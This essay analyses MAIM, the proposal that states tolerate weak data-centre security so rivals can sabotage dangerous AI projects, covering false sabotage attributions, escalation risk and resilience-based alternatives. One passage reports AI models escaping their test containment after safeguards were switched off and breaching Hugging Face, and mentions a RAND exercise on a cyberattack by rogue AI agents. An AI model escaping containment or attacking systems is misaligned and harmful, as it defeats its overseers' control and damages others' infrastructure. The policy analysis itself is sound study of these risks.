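*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends that states keep their data centres exposed to attack. According to Delaney, preferring MAIM to an American race also implies deliberately not aiming for security level five, the highest on RAND's scale. Rivals could then see what was happening inside a laboratory and interfere through cyberattacks, which would give them less reason to use missiles.

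The best argument for tolerating weak security is that a state may be less likely to panic if it can watch its rival's work, and has an alternative to bombing a dangerous project if it can stop it with malware.

But this arrangement would be hard to maintain. A weakness left open for China is also open to Russia and perhaps to criminals, who may want to steal the model rather than sabotage it. Leaving it open therefore conflicts with the same strategy's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A developer also couldn't easily protect its weights while leaving its training code exposed, because strict access control protects both.

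Each side would also be tempted to cheat by secretly fixing its flaws. During the Cold War, a government could count its rival's missile defences from satellite photographs, but it can't count software patches that way. The only sure way to test whether a rival's cluster is still vulnerable is to break into it, which the rival could easily mistake for the start of an attack. A company would find it hard to explain to shareholders and customers why it had left a known flaw in place so that a foreign government could exploit it.

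### Accidents that look like attacks

A government that expects sabotage will mistake accidents for it. Large clusters fail several times a day for ordinary reasons, so even careful investigators would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one in 200 serious training failures is sabotage, and that investigators recognise 90 percent of sabotage but wrongly suspect it in five percent of accidents. Of 2,000 serious failures, ten would be attacks, and investigators would identify nine. They would also blame a foreign power for about 100 accidents, so only about one accusation in twelve would be correct.

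This complicates the main alternative to MAIM that Wildeford and Delaney describe, in which the United States hardens its projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call the strategy risky. A firm promise to retaliate discourages attackers, but it also makes it more dangerous to misjudge whether an attack happened.

Even a real intrusion may not be a hostile act. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* attributes the breach of Hugging Face to human error and hubris rather than malice. It says OpenAI had switched off many of its models' safeguards for a test, and the models escaped the environment meant to contain them. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect Washington. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global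 cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had a key need to identify who was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

A mistake would be most dangerous higher up the escalation ladder. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch a long-range conventional missile strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. American officials might therefore have only minutes to decide whether an attack on a data centre was the start of a nuclear war. The RAND critics, quoted by Mazarr, warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

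Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that agreed red lines, inspections and regular talks would make a mistake less likely. They are right that the temptation exists anyway, but their defence supports talks and inspections better than it supports sabotage, since states could hold talks and allow inspections without threatening sabotage.

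### Policy is moving towards protection

MAIM still appears to be a proposal from outside government. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is publicly known to have adopted it as doctrine, and neither seems to have formally rejected it. The Center for AI Safety still urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action". Stokes, whose report TechRadar describes, takes the idea of sabotaging a Chinese project seriously, but he is a former official.

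Most of the recent American proposals would make AI projects harder to sabotage. ARI (2026), a Washington advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and protect it as a whole. In *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the American Security Project asks Congress to deal with the most acute weaknesses of data centres. Foreign sabotage will become less reliable if these measures work, although neither proposal is mainly a reply to MAIM.

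Two of the original RAND critics have proposed replacing MAIM with resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and harden those projects in case the promise fails. He argues that nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to do so. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI ecosystem more resilient, along with developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

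Others hope to avoid the choice between threats and fortification. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the gain from racing is small or negative, and even weak sabotage might deter a government that understood this, though it would be difficult to convince both governments.

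Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would invite panic. Mazarr expects the opposite, because a state that trusts its projects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first. But resilience reduces only the fear of being attacked. A state that is falling behind fears what its rival will do after winning, and it will be more afraid if nobody can sabotage the rival's clusters. Mazarr's answer is that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, none of which gives one side a decisive advantage. If he is wrong, the state that is behind would still want to stop its rival, and by then missile strikes might be its only way to do so.
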